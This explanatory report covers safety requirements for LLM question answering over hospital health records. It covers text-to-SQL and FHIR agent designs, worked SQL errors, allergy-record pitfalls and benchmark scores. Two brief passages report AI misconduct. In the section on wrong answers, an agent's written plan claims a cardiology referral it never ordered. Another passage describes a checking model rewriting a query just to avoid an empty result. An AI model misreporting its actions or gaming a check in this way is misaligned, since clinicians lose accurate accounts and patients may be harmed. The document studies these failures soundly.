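# Safety requirements for LLM question answering over electronic health records

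## What does it mean to ask a patient record a question in plain language?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital store of a patient's data, including admissions, laboratory results, drugs, diagnoses, and doctors' and nurses' notes. Hospital staff have long used screens and search forms to look things up in it. Some hospitals now also let clinicians type a question as they would ask a colleague ("what was her last potassium?") and get back a sentence or a table. These systems use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Safety requirements specify what such a system must demonstrate before a clinician acts on its answers, and they depend heavily on how the system gets from the question to the answer.

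Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023), who built the *EHRSQL* test questions from a poll of hospital staff, point out that most staff can search patient records only through pre-defined rules, and that going beyond them takes special training. A nurse can open the list of lab results because somebody programmed that screen, but a question that no programmer foresaw has to go to a specialist.

### Tables, notes and a query

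Part of an EHR consists of tables. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the tables in MIMIC-IV, a research copy of one Boston hospital's records. One table has a row for each patient, with gender, age and date of death, and another holds laboratory measurements. Doctors' prescriptions are in one table and the doses that nurses actually gave are in another. Diagnoses are stored as codes from an international classification, which trained coders assign for billing after reading the signed notes. Each patient has a number that appears in every table and links that patient's rows. The database's schema describes which tables exist, which columns they have and how they link.

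The other part is free text, and there is a lot of it. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at the emergency departments of a Wisconsin health system. The median patient had 5 notes with 1,735 words in 2006 and 359 notes with 58,662 words in 2022, when nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts leave out laboratory and radiology reports. An emergency physician who takes three new patients an hour has about twenty minutes in total for each.

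Hospital software usually retrieves data from tables with SQL, the standard language for asking a database for data. Two invented tables are enough to show how it works. The first lists patients:

| patient_id | name | birth_year |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Anna Berg | 1957 |
| 102 | Paul Stone | 1970 |

The other lists laboratory results:

| patient_id | test | taken_at | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | potassium | 2 March, 06:10 | 3.4 |
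| 101 | sodium | 2 March, 06:10 | 139 |
| 101 | potassium | 2 March, 18:40 | 4.1 |
| 102 | potassium | 3 March, 07:00 | 5.6 |

The question "What is Anna Berg's latest potassium?" becomes this query:

```
SELECT lab_results.value, lab_results.taken_at
FROM patients
JOIN lab_results ON lab_results.patient_id = patients.patient_id
WHERE patients.name = 'Anna Berg'
AND lab_results.test = 'potassium'
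ORDER BY lab_results.taken_at DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Read aloud, line by line:

- Return the value and the time of the measurement.
- Start from the table of patients.
- Attach to each patient the lab results that carry the same patient number.
- Keep only the rows for Anna Berg.
- Of those, keep only potassium.
- Put the most recent first.
- Return one row and stop.

The database returns 4.1, taken at 18:40. If the query uses ASC (ascending) instead of DESC (descending), the database returns the morning's value, 3.4, without an error message.

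Real queries are longer. In MIMIC-IV the laboratory table holds an item number instead of the word "potassium", so even this question needs another table that matches numbers to names. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for putting questions to MIMIC-IV, gives the query for a harder question: which three drugs did doctors most often prescribe to patients of 60 or over, after a diagnosis of anaemia and during the same hospital stay? The query is 35 lines long, uses four tables and has another query nested inside it.

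### Three ways to produce an answer

In text-to-SQL, the LLM receives the question, is given the database schema or looks it up, and writes an SQL query. Ordinary software then runs the query, and the LLM may turn the resulting rows into a sentence. M3 works this way and returns the SQL with the answer. Of the three designs, this one leaves the most exact trace, because the query states completely how the database selected the data. Anyone who can read SQL can check each condition, rerun the query on the same data and compare the rows with the final sentence. The query does not show why the model chose one column over another, though a transcript of the session may give some indication.

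Most published work on querying records studies text-to-SQL on research databases, but hospitals have reason to build differently because clinicians need current data. Stanford's developers began with the hospital's reporting database, which has a standard schema but takes in new data only once a night. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how they tried to combine it with a live message feed, found the combination hard to maintain, and moved to FHIR.

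FHIR is the standard format and interface through which health record systems exchange data. It represents data as "resources", small nested documents that refer to one another, rather than as flat tables. A resource might be a patient, an observation such as a lab value, a medication order, or a clinical note. Programs fetch resources with short requests. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a test of question answering over FHIR data, gives the pattern `Observation?patient=XXX&code=YYY&date=geZZZ`, which requests patient XXX's observations with code YYY dated ZZZ or later. An LLM using FHIR this way works as an agent. It sends a request, then uses the response to decide whether to send another or answer. It cannot tell from a question's wording how much it will have to fetch. The average patient in FHIR-AgentBench has about 9,000 resources. Four in five questions require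 two or fewer, but the most demanding requires 2,257.

Agents can also do more than answer questions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on consultation cases that include ordering drugs and tests and writing up a plan, using a test server loaded with altered real records. The agents needed an average of 27 calls per task. Connections to live records can be narrower. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, ChatGPT's link to records from Epic, a large EHR vendor, is read-only.

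An agent leaves a log of its steps. Liu and colleagues' software logged every model response, every call and all the data returned. A reviewer can use such a log to see whether the agent requested the medication list, and for which dates. The step from the last returned data to the final answer is harder to check, because the model works in text at that point and no formal query records which of the retrieved values it used.

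*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gave an LLM at Keio University Hospital in Japan a few fixed tools for querying the hospital's data warehouse, a copy of the record that refreshes every 24 hours. Programmers had already written the SQL in each tool, and the model only chose a tool and filled in the patient and the dates. Given correct arguments, the tools always returned correct data. The researchers logged the prompt, the tool, its arguments, its response and the final output, so they could trace each error to the step where it arose. In one case the antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported that the patient had been given two antibiotics. Both names came from the worked examples in the prompt, which a clinician could not have known from the answer alone.

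The third way doesn't query for the particular fact. Software loads the patient's chart, or a large part of it, into the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the model answers from that text. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's ChatEHR does this. The user picks the kinds of data and the time range, and the platform assembles the record, mostly through FHIR. If the text exceeds the model's window, the platform splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. This method also uses FHIR, but ordinary software fetches the data and the model does not choose what to request.

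The obvious difficulty is length. Models measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The median Wisconsin chart of 2022 had about 98,000 tokens of notes, and a quarter of the charts had more than 279,000. In the raw FHIR format, the average record in FHIR-AgentBench took about 3 million tokens, more than any model available for the study could process at once. Stanford's engineers first convert the data into a more compact form. It is less clear how much length hurts accuracy. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest. The quarters also differed in their patients and questions, and the longest record had under 27,000 tokens, so the result is reassuring only about short charts.

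Whole-chart reading leaves the least evidence of where an answer came from. A hospital can keep the question, the answer, and a record of which data it loaded, and Stanford logs its model calls and keeps system metadata for auditing. But unless the developers have added citations, the system doesn't identify the passage that supports an answer, so a person has to search the chart to check it.

### One patient or many

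A question can concern one patient, such as "What is the latest potassium?", or a group, such as "How many patients on warfarin fell?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, so a fall can cause serious bleeding. Lee, Hwang and colleagues collected questions from 222 hospital staff and sorted them into these two classes and a small third one for questions that involve no patient, such as how a drug is taken.

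The designs do not handle single-patient and group questions equally well. A whole-chart system like Stanford's opens one patient's record at a time. An agent could in principle search thousands of patients' records over FHIR, but Lee and colleagues left group questions out of FHIR-AgentBench because servers return that much data page by page and limit the rate of requests, so most of the test time would have been spent waiting. Group questions are therefore mostly better suited to SQL and to databases built for reporting and research.

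A clinician who asks about one patient usually knows something about that patient and can easily check the chart, so they may well question a potassium value that doesn't fit. They are least likely to notice an error when the answer is "none". *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a test of methods for checking queries, gives a missed penicillin allergy as an example of the harm a wrong query can do, and the clinician would see the same answer if the patient had no allergy. An empty result is not itself a warning sign, because the correct answer is empty for about 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench.

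An answer about a group of patients can't be checked at the bedside. When Al Attrach and colleagues asked M3 how many current patients were 60 or over, it answered 44, but the right number was 1. The model had counted everyone without a recorded date of death, when the question was about people still in hospital. Because 44 is plausible in a database of 100 patients, catching the mistake would have required reading the query or recounting by hand. SCARE gives a simpler example, in which a query for the number of people admitted counts admissions instead, so a person with three stays is counted three times. In version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, which has 431,231 hospital stays by 180,733 patients, that mistake would more than double the answer.

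SQL also can't fully answer the warfarin question, because a count from the tables will miss any fall that a nurse describes in a note but nobody codes.

### The databases behind the research

Privacy law keeps most researchers from using live records, so the studies rely on three public databases. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, which covers critical care patients at one large hospital. MIMIC-IV covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019, and its current release has about 365,000 people. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the third, which has over 200,000 admissions, all to intensive care, at many hospitals across the United States. Its data come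 from a telehealth programme that monitors intensive care units.

All three are de-identified, meaning that their makers removed information that could reveal who a patient is. For MIMIC-IV, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues replaced patient numbers with random ones, blanked out identifying details in the notes, and shifted dates by a different offset for each patient. Intervals within one patient's record stay correct, but dates can't be compared across patients, so "how many people came in last week?" has no true answer in the released data. To make such questions answerable, test builders create an artificial shared calendar. Lee, Hwang and colleagues, working with MIMIC-III and eICU, moved all admissions into the years 2100 to 2105, set the present to the last minute of 2105, and deleted everything later.

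The benchmarks also shrink the databases. SCARE's version of MIMIC-III has 5 tables with 50 columns, its MIMIC-IV has 7 tables with 112 columns, and its eICU has 10 tables with 72 columns. M3 and FHIR-AgentBench both ran their tests on the small demonstration edition of MIMIC-IV. Some benchmarks clean up the contents too. EHRSQL's version of MIMIC-IV always spells one sedative "lorazepam", while the original data have both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam", so a query for one spelling can miss the other. A good score on such a database is evidence that a model can write SQL for a small, clean schema, but it is much weaker evidence about a hospital's live record, with its extra tables and local spellings, or about a system that reads charts and writes no SQL.

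### Why a wrong answer is hard to see

All designs share a safety problem. A wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one, and the person asking usually cannot check how the system arrived at it. A query that misreads the question still returns a number, and an LLM that reports the morning's potassium instead of the evening's sounds just as confident. Al Attrach and colleagues warn that non-experts can find such errors hard to detect for this reason. They show the SQL so that an expert can review it, but Lee, Chay and Choi note that clinicians are often unfamiliar with SQL, and plain-language questions are meant to let people query records without learning it.

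## How does a query that runs without error give a wrong answer about a patient?

A database rejects a query that breaks the grammar of SQL or names a table or column that does not exist. It runs almost any other query and returns a result, because it cannot check whether the query fits the question. That result can be wrong because the model requested the wrong data, because the question was ambiguous, or because somebody entered the wrong fact in the record or left it out. Better models help with writing queries and somewhat with interpreting ambiguous questions. They do not fix errors in the record, since even a perfect query returns only what was entered.

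### Errors in the query

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A high value usually means the kidneys are working poorly, and doctors then reduce the dose of many drugs. Suppose a doctor asks for Anna Berg's highest creatinine during her current stay. This invented table shows her results. Stay 9001 ended in January, and stay 9002 is the current one.

| stay_id | taken_at | value | unit | status |
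|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9001 | 11 January, 07:00 | 2.1 | mg/dL | final |
| 9002 | 2 March, 06:10 | 1.1 | mg/dL | final |
| 9002 | 3 March, 06:00 | 106 | µmol/L | final |
| 9002 | 3 March, 09:15 | 4.8 | mg/dL | cancelled |

A model might write:

```
SELECT MAX(value)
FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 101
AND test = 'creatinine';
```

The query returns 106. Repairing one fault at a time produces two more wrong numbers before the right one:

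| Change to the query | Result | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | A value in µmol/L, compared with values in mg/dL |
| Divide values in µmol/L by 88.4 to get mg/dL | 4.8 | A result that the laboratory cancelled |
| Also leave out cancelled results | 2.1 | The January stay |
| Also keep only stay 9002 | 1.2 | 106 µmol/L on 3 March, the right answer |

A doctor would probably recognize a creatinine of 106 mg/dL as an error. The other two wrong numbers are more dangerous because sick patients do have such values. A creatinine of 4.8 suggests severe kidney failure, and 2.1 could lead a doctor to halve an antibiotic dose that Anna needs in full. Queries need to exclude cancelled results but keep corrected ones. If the laboratory marks a replacement value "corrected", a query that keeps only rows marked "final" drops the laboratory's corrected value.

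EHRSQL, the main benchmark, can't show how often models get units wrong. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues prepared its databases, they kept only the values in each lab test's most common unit, and their reference queries return lab values without units. A model could therefore score perfectly and still mix mg/dL with µmol/L in a live hospital. Agents can also confuse a patient's current hospital stay with past ones. Lee, Bach and colleagues saw this in tests of agents that work over FHIR, and Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) give an example from an SQL agent in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*.

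Counting goes wrong when one patient fills several rows. The SCARE query that counts admissions instead of people is a single line:

```
SELECT count(subject_id) FROM admissions
```

On an invented table with Anna's two stays and one stay by Paul Stone, it returns 3. With `count(DISTINCT subject_id)` it returns 2.

DISTINCT doesn't cure every kind of double counting. Suppose that it is 14:00 on 3 March and Anna's doctor asks how much paracetamol she has had today. The invented table of doses has three rows for her, each of 1,000 mg. The model writes:

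```
SELECT SUM(doses.mg)
FROM doses
JOIN admissions ON admissions.patient_id = doses.patient_id
WHERE doses.patient_id = 101
AND doses.drug = 'paracetamol'
AND doses.given_at >= '2026-03-03 00:00';
```

The join attaches every dose to every stay with the same patient number. Anna has two stays, so three doses become six rows and the sum is 6,000 mg, well above the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg in 24 hours. A doctor who believed this total would withhold pain relief and might start treating an overdose. Changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT doses.mg)` gives 1,000 mg, which is too low, because all three doses are the same size and the database counts only one of them. Dropping the join, which the question doesn't need, gives the correct total of 3,000 mg.

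That number is still wrong for "today" because this database stores times in UTC, and the hospital's clock is five hours behind. The earliest dose is stored as 01:30 on 3 March, but the nurse gave it at 20:30 on 2 March. A query that starts from local midnight returns 2,000.

Names cause a different kind of failure, because the query tends to find nothing at all. Paul Stone takes warfarin, and the invented prescription table lists it under a brand name, "Coumadin 5 mg tablet":

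```
SELECT drug
FROM prescriptions
WHERE patient_id = 102
AND drug = 'warfarin';
```

A query can return no rows for a drug the patient takes because it searches for a different name from the one in the table. A search for "blood thinner" would fail too, because no drug in the table is called that. In the EHRSQL benchmark, a model answering a question about "the method for ingestion of danazol" searched for a drug called "ingestion of danazol". Lee, Chay and Choi show a query for patients who had a "procedure on single vessel" that searches for the title "single vessel", which does not match the stored title. Similar errors occur in FHIR systems, where a medication order often holds only a link to a separate resource with the drug's name. The agents that Lee, Bach and colleagues tested consistently failed to follow this link. They also often filtered laboratory results by the readable label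 instead of the standard code, which gave incomplete or wrong results. Matching on codes that tie brands to ingredients is safer than matching on words.

A query can also find the right name in the wrong table. "Has Anna had her ceftriaxone?" is a question about a dose, but a model may look up the order:

```
SELECT drug, ordered_at
FROM prescriptions
WHERE patient_id = 101
AND drug = 'ceftriaxone';
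```

A query can run correctly on the wrong table. Suppose a patient's antibiotic, ceftriaxone, was ordered but not given because her drip had come out. The LLM searches the table of orders, finds one row with the time 08:00, and reports that she received the antibiotic then. The table of doses that nurses gave has no ceftriaxone for her, so the right answer is that a doctor ordered it at 08:00 and the record shows no dose. In a real example from SCARE, a model asked for a patient's last anion gap, a laboratory value, searched the table of bedside measurements.

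### Errors in the question

The paracetamol question was also ambiguous, and better SQL can't settle which total the doctor wanted. The limit of 4,000 mg applies to any 24 hours, so a doctor deciding on the next dose needs the total since 14:00 yesterday, which is 3,000 mg. The total for "today" is 2,000 mg, which correctly answers the question as worded, but a doctor relying on it would think there was room for two more doses when there is room for only one.

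EHRSQL, a benchmark by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, gives time phrases fixed meanings. "Last year" means the previous calendar year, and "one year ago" means exactly twelve months earlier. The benchmark sets the present at the last minute of 2105, so "since last year" starts on 1 January 2104 and "since one year ago" starts on 31 December 2104, a difference of almost a year of data. The "current" hospital visit is the one with no discharge time. A model trained on the benchmark learns these rules, which the clinicians typing the questions have never seen.

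Shorter questions are even more ambiguous. SCARE includes the one-word question "Sodium?", for which a model wrote a query that looks up the word "Sodium" in the list of laboratory tests. The query returns only the word "Sodium", which a person would recognize as nonsense, but other vague questions can return plausible numbers. Another SCARE question asks how many patients received a drug "in enough doses", and the query ignored "enough" and returned a count. EHRSQL scores give little information about this problem because Lee, Hwang and colleagues told hospital staff not to submit ambiguous questions and filtered out those they received anyway.

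### "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?"

The allergy question is worth working through in full because it involves all three sources of error and a wrong answer can kill a patient. The four patients are invented.

| Patient | Allergy table | Notes | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Stone (102) | amoxicillin: hives | nothing | Recorded allergy to a penicillin |
| Maria Lind (103) | "no known allergies" | nothing | Asked, and reported none |
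| Jonas Falk (104) | no row | "throat swelled after penicillin as a child" | Probable allergy |
| Eva Holm (105) | no row | nothing | Unknown, because nobody asked |

A doctor asks whether Paul Stone is allergic to penicillin, and the model writes:

```
SELECT substance, reaction
FROM allergies
WHERE patient_id = 102
AND substance = 'penicillin';
```

The database looks for a row with the exact word "penicillin", finds "amoxicillin" and returns nothing. The LLM turns the empty result into a sentence: "Paul Stone has no known allergy to penicillin." Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the doctor may prescribe the drug that gave him hives, or a closely related one. The same query also returns nothing for the other patients, so the system gives the same answer for all four, although their situations differ and the answer is true only of Maria Lind.

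A better query doesn't search for the drug. It asks for every row in the allergy table for that patient and leaves the matching to a later step:

```
SELECT substance, reaction
FROM allergies
WHERE patient_id = 102;
```

The query now returns Paul's amoxicillin entry and Maria's entry that she has no known allergies. It still returns nothing for Jonas and Eva. Finding Jonas's reaction requires searching his notes, and the only way to find out about Eva is to ask her. A system designed to read the whole chart might do better with Jonas, but only if the software loads the right part of it. In a design like Stanford's, a note from his childhood could easily fall outside the time range the user chose.

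An empty result means only that no row in the table met the query's conditions. "No known allergy" is a clinical finding, recorded after somebody asked the patient. The *US Core AllergyIntolerance Profile* from HL7, the organisation that publishes the FHIR standard for exchanging records, has one code for "no known allergy" and another for "patient not asked". Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, which documents the record vendor's FHIR interface, also uses a code for "no known allergies" but conveys "not asked" through an empty response. An agent that reads that empty response as "no allergies" could report that a patient has none when nobody asked. The same page warns developers not to filter allergies by status where patient safety is at stake, because entries need not have a status. An agent that requests only "active" allergies could therefore miss a real one.

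HL7's *Empty Sections and Missing Data*, part of a standard for patient summaries, lists reasons why a summary may lack data: none exist, the sender may not share them, or they do not matter for the summary's purpose. If the allergy section has no entries, the sender must give a reason, such as "unavailable" or "notasked". A question-answering system can follow the same rule. For Eva Holm, it could answer, "The allergy table has no entry for this patient, and there is no record that anyone asked." If it did not search the notes, it should say so.

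Allergy entries are missing often enough that the wording of an answer matters. Foreman, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records*, examined the records of 96,708 patients at three public hospitals in South Australia. Only 44.5% had any entry in the allergy module, and about two-thirds of those entries were explicit statements that the patient had no known allergies. A system that reported every empty result as "no known allergies" would have said this about more than half the patients when nobody had recorded it. The hospitals had only recently installed the record system, so fewer entries may be missing where one has run for years.

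In that study, staff had typed the allergen's name as free text for 974 reactions (3.6%), which stops the software from checking new prescriptions against it. Most of these allergens were available in the drop-down list, and staff had often misspelled the names they typed or used everyday terms such as "X-ray dye". A query that listed every penicillin by its proper name would still miss any misspelled entries.

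Benchmarks rarely test empty results well. EHRSQL has questions about what a patient is allergic to, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues checked that every reference query returns at least one answer, so a patient with an empty allergy list never comes up. FHIR-AgentBench does include questions with empty answers, but its retrieval measure gives full marks when the agent finds nothing and there was nothing to find, so an agent with a broken search scores perfectly on those questions. A fairer test would include the same question about a patient who has the entry. Telling a model to keep trying until some rows appear doesn't help either. In SCARE, a query for the question "Albumin?" returned nothing, and a checking model could rewrite it to look up the name of the test just to avoid the empty result.

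### Errors in the record

Jonas Falk and Eva Holm show how a record can mislead by omission. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* notes that allergy information also sits in laboratory results, nursing charts and notes, which are not connected to the allergy section, so parts of the same record can disagree. Some allergies are missing because nobody recorded them. *Documentation of Drug and Non‐Drug Allergies in Public Hospital Electronic Health Records* reports a UK survey in which 45% of 103 clinicians said they recorded non-drug allergies only sometimes, rarely or never, and only 46% recorded latex allergies. The figures are rough because about a tenth of the invited members of a professional allergy society replied, but one would expect allergy specialists to be the most careful about recording allergies.

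A record can also contain false entries. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) describes penicillin allergies wrongly recorded as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for Wilson's disease and severe rheumatoid arthritis that is not an antibiotic. In some prescribing systems, typing "penicill" into a search by drug name brings up only penicillamine, because "penicillin" is the name of a group of drugs. Other systems list both alphabetically, with penicillamine first. Staff select penicillamine by mistake, and record sharing can then copy the error to other hospitals and surgeries. NHS England found 315 relevant incident reports from 2021 to 2023. In one, a GP's record listed a nursing-home patient's known penicillin allergy as penicillamine. The patient received penicillin for an infection, had an anaphylactic reaction and died.

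No query could have corrected that record. A search for "penicillin" would have missed the entry, and a query for all the patient's allergies would have returned "penicillamine", as recorded. The second result is still much safer, because a clinician may question such a rare allergy. *Incorrect Recording of Penicillamine Allergy* (2026), from Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes ICB, a local NHS body in England, reports that about 4% of the patients with a probable mistake of this kind had no penicillin allergy recorded in any other form, so the unusual drug name was the only clue. For the other 96%, a system that returned the whole list would have shown the true allergy next to the false one.

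Old entries cause errors in the other direction. According to NHS England, about 6% of people's records carry a penicillin allergy label, and as many as 90–95% of those labels are thought to be inaccurate. A query may therefore correctly report a recorded allergy that the patient doesn't have. The patient may then be given a second-choice antibiotic, which can lead to less effective treatment of serious infections and a longer hospital stay. Notes can also be out of date. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and edit it, so "started on heparin today", written on Monday, can reappear in Friday's note under Friday's date. A model that reads the whole chart has no reliable way to tell the copy from a new observation.

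Some records lack a fact that the question needs. MIMIC-III has no times for diagnoses, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues set each diagnosis to the time of admission. The answer that the benchmark counts as correct for a question about drugs prescribed after a diagnosis therefore depends on this substitution. They also treat a patient without a discharge time as still in hospital, which works when discharge times are complete, but on a live ward one forgotten discharge entry leaves a patient listed as current for weeks.

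### From a wrong answer to a patient

Wrong facts about a patient can lead to the wrong treatment or dose. Liu and colleagues published one failure from PhysicianBench in full, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 managed a patient whose adrenal glands made too little hormone. The agent retrieved the relevant records, including a diagnosis code that it then left out of its output. It took a raised laboratory value as proof of a different form of the disease and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug the patient did not need, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. Its written plan also included an urgent cardiology referral that it never ordered. The error began after retrieval, when the model chose which data to use.

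A query can also return another patient's result. For example, a query that selects the patient with `WHERE patients.name = 'Anna Berg'` and returns the latest potassium result works as long as the hospital has only one Anna Berg. If a second Anna Berg has a potassium of 5.9, measured an hour after the first woman's, the query returns 5.9, which can call for urgent treatment. The result doesn't show the mix-up unless it includes the patient number and date of birth. Systems that open one chart before the question arrives avoid this problem if the clinician has opened the right chart, but an agent that fills in the patient number itself can still choose the wrong patient.

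Errors in group counts harm patients more slowly, through decisions about staffing, purchasing or which treatment a hospital prefers. If a ward counts stays instead of patients, people who are readmitted often make a condition look more common than it is. A less obvious error comes from EHRSQL's rule for survival rates, which counts a patient as a survivor if there is no death record within the chosen number of years. Someone diagnosed last year therefore counts as a five-year survivor, as does someone who died at home if the hospital never learned of the death. This repeats the allergy mistake on a larger scale by treating a missing row as good news. A hospital comparing two treatments this way would tend to favour whichever it introduced more recently.

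The penicillamine death is documented harm from a wrong record, and no LLM was involved. Studies of LLM-written queries can't provide a comparable count of harms, because EHRSQL, SCARE, FHIR-AgentBench and PhysicianBench all run on research data or test servers, where an error never reaches a patient. Incident reports contain only the errors that somebody noticed. NHS England attributes the low or absent harm in the other 314 cases to staff who spotted the problem in time. Those staff could see the entry itself, but a clinician who receives only the sentence "no known penicillin allergy" doesn't see the word "penicillamine", which might have prompted a second look.

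## How accurately do language models query health records today?

Published scores run from about 95% for models that read short cancer charts down to 46% for the best agent on complete clinical tasks. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in how answers are graded, so a score means little without those details. Scores also go out of date quickly. Most of the tested models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest from spring 2026.

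### What counts as a correct answer

Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. A program runs both queries on the same database and compares only the results, because many differently worded queries can answer the same question correctly.

A wrong query can therefore be marked correct by luck. The potassium query with ASC in place of DESC gets Anna Berg's latest value wrong. For Paul Stone, who has only one potassium result, the same query returns 5.6, which is right. A benchmark that contained only the question about Paul would count the query as correct. Such matches are more likely in small databases, because a query that omits a condition often returns no extra rows.

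Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found wrong queries that returned the right results in BIRD, a widely used general benchmark with questions about databases from 37 fields. For a question about the slowest lap in a motor race, the reference query sorted lap times stored as text. Text sorts character by character, so an 11-minute lap ranks as faster than a 2-minute lap. The mistake didn't show until they added an 11-minute lap to the data. They had to change the data for 6 of the 100 questions they examined to tell wrong queries from right ones. Sorting numbers as text in a hospital database would rank a haemoglobin of 9.8 above one of 10.2.

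A correct query can also be marked wrong. If the reference query returns a heart rate as 90 and the generated query returns 90.0, a program that compares results as text finds a mismatch. An extra column, such as the time of the measurement, can also cause a mismatch. Lee, Chay and Choi list unneeded rounding among the errors in the queries they collected for SCARE. In Spider 2.0-Snow, another general benchmark, Jin and Zhu found seven questions for which a query was marked correct only if it removed quotation marks from the output, although this requirement was not in the questions.

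Execution accuracy also gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, whereas the Reliability Score subtracts a penalty for the wrong answer.

### Where the clinical questions come from

Much of the research on clinical text-to-SQL relies on two sets of questions. One is MIMICSQL, which Wang, Shi and Reddy published in 2020. According to Lee, Hwang and colleagues, software generated its questions from fixed rules and crowd workers filtered them. The queries are simple and use only five tables of MIMIC-III.

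EHRSQL followed in 2022, built from 1,742 questions that Lee, Hwang and colleagues collected by polling staff at Konyang University Hospital in South Korea. They discarded or merged many of the questions and turned the rest into 230 templates, which are questions with gaps, such as "Count the number of hospital visits of patient {patient_id}". Four graduate students spent five months writing the SQL. Software then filled the gaps with patient numbers, drug names and time phrases. People wrote an average of 21 rephrasings of each template, and language models generated an average of 47. The finished set has 24,411 items.

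Of the 230 templates, 56 are for questions that the database cannot answer, such as what effect a drug has. These questions make up a third of the validation and test sets. The EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a public competition, later tested how well systems refuse such questions.

All the templates for answerable questions appear in both the training and test data. A model might train on "Has patient 2518 received any procedure since 2104?" and be tested on "Did patient 6990 undergo a procedure last year?" It has to change the patient number and the time condition, but it has already seen which tables to use and how to link them. Most names in the questions also match those in the database, so a model never has to work out that warfarin is stored as "Coumadin".

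Scores on such a test can be very high. T5-base, a small language model that Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained on EHRSQL, returned the right result for about 95% of the answerable test questions in both databases. They also tested GAP, a system built for general databases, without training it on EHRSQL. GAP could express the reference queries for only 107 of 1,515 questions, and it got 5 of those 107 right. The two systems differ in design as well as training, so shared templates cannot explain the whole gap. The 95% score is useful evidence for a hospital that wants to train a model on the questions its staff ask most often, but poor evidence of how the model would handle a question in a form that nobody foresaw.

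### Scores for models that write SQL

In 2025, Lee, Chay and Choi ran seven systems of different kinds to generate queries for SCARE, and measured the execution accuracy of each. The questions for MIMIC-IV and eICU come from EHRSQL templates, and those for MIMIC-III come from MIMICSQL.

| System | Model | MIMIC-IV | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 72.4% | 69.0% | 85.9% |
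| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 69.3% | 62.3% | 86.9% |
| MAC-SQL, several cooperating agents | GPT-4o | 66.0% | 59.5% | 75.7% |
| LLM-SQL, a prompt with examples | GPT-4o | 61.1% | 60.2% | 74.4% |
| DIN-SQL, splits the task into steps | GPT-4o | 59.8% | 56.3% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | DeepSeek R1-70B | 46.7% | 54.2% | 76.0% |
| CodeS-15B, specialized for SQL | CodeS-15B | 24.0% | 15.1% | 62.0% |

The paper also reports column averages of 40.1, 38.2 and 65.8, but the seven systems' scores average 57.0, 53.8 and 76.8.

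Even the best system got more than a quarter of the MIMIC-IV questions wrong. Scores on MIMIC-III are high because the questions are easier, with about 27% of MIMICSQL's queries using a time column, compared with 93% of EHRSQL's. The three systems built on GPT-4o scored within about six points of one another on MIMIC-IV, although one is a plain prompt and another a team of agents. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than how the system used it, since o4-mini beat all three.

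All seven systems are old by now. The newest, o4-mini and Qwen3-32B, came out in April 2025, so the table shows what models could do then. EHRSQL has also been public for years, and its questions may have been in the general models' training data, which would raise their scores.

*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on harder questions. Experts wrote 633 questions about groups of patients in MIMIC-IV. In one of the easier ones, a doctor with a 64-year-old patient asks how the length of prescriptions for amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, varies among women aged 59 to 69. The harder ones combine diagnosis codes, time windows, readmissions and deaths. The researchers tested 22 models and let each repair a query up to twice when the database returned an error message.

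GPT-5 graded each answer against two checklists, rather than by execution accuracy. For the result, it checked for the right columns and for numbers within clinically plausible ranges. For the SQL, it compared the query with the reference query, and a query that failed on an essential point, such as choosing the wrong patients, lost all credit for that branch of the checklist.

| Model | Result score | SQL score |
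|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.4 | 45.9 |
| MedGemma-27B, adapted for medicine | 4.0 | 20.9 |

The gap between the two scores should worry hospitals. Some of it may come from a grader that is too strict about valid alternative queries, but the rest comes from queries that select the wrong patients and return a believable number, which is a dangerous kind of error. In a sample of 60 GPT-5-mini cases, Shen and colleagues traced 54% of the errors to the choice of patients or codes, for example when a query searched for keywords instead of the diagnosis codes the question required.

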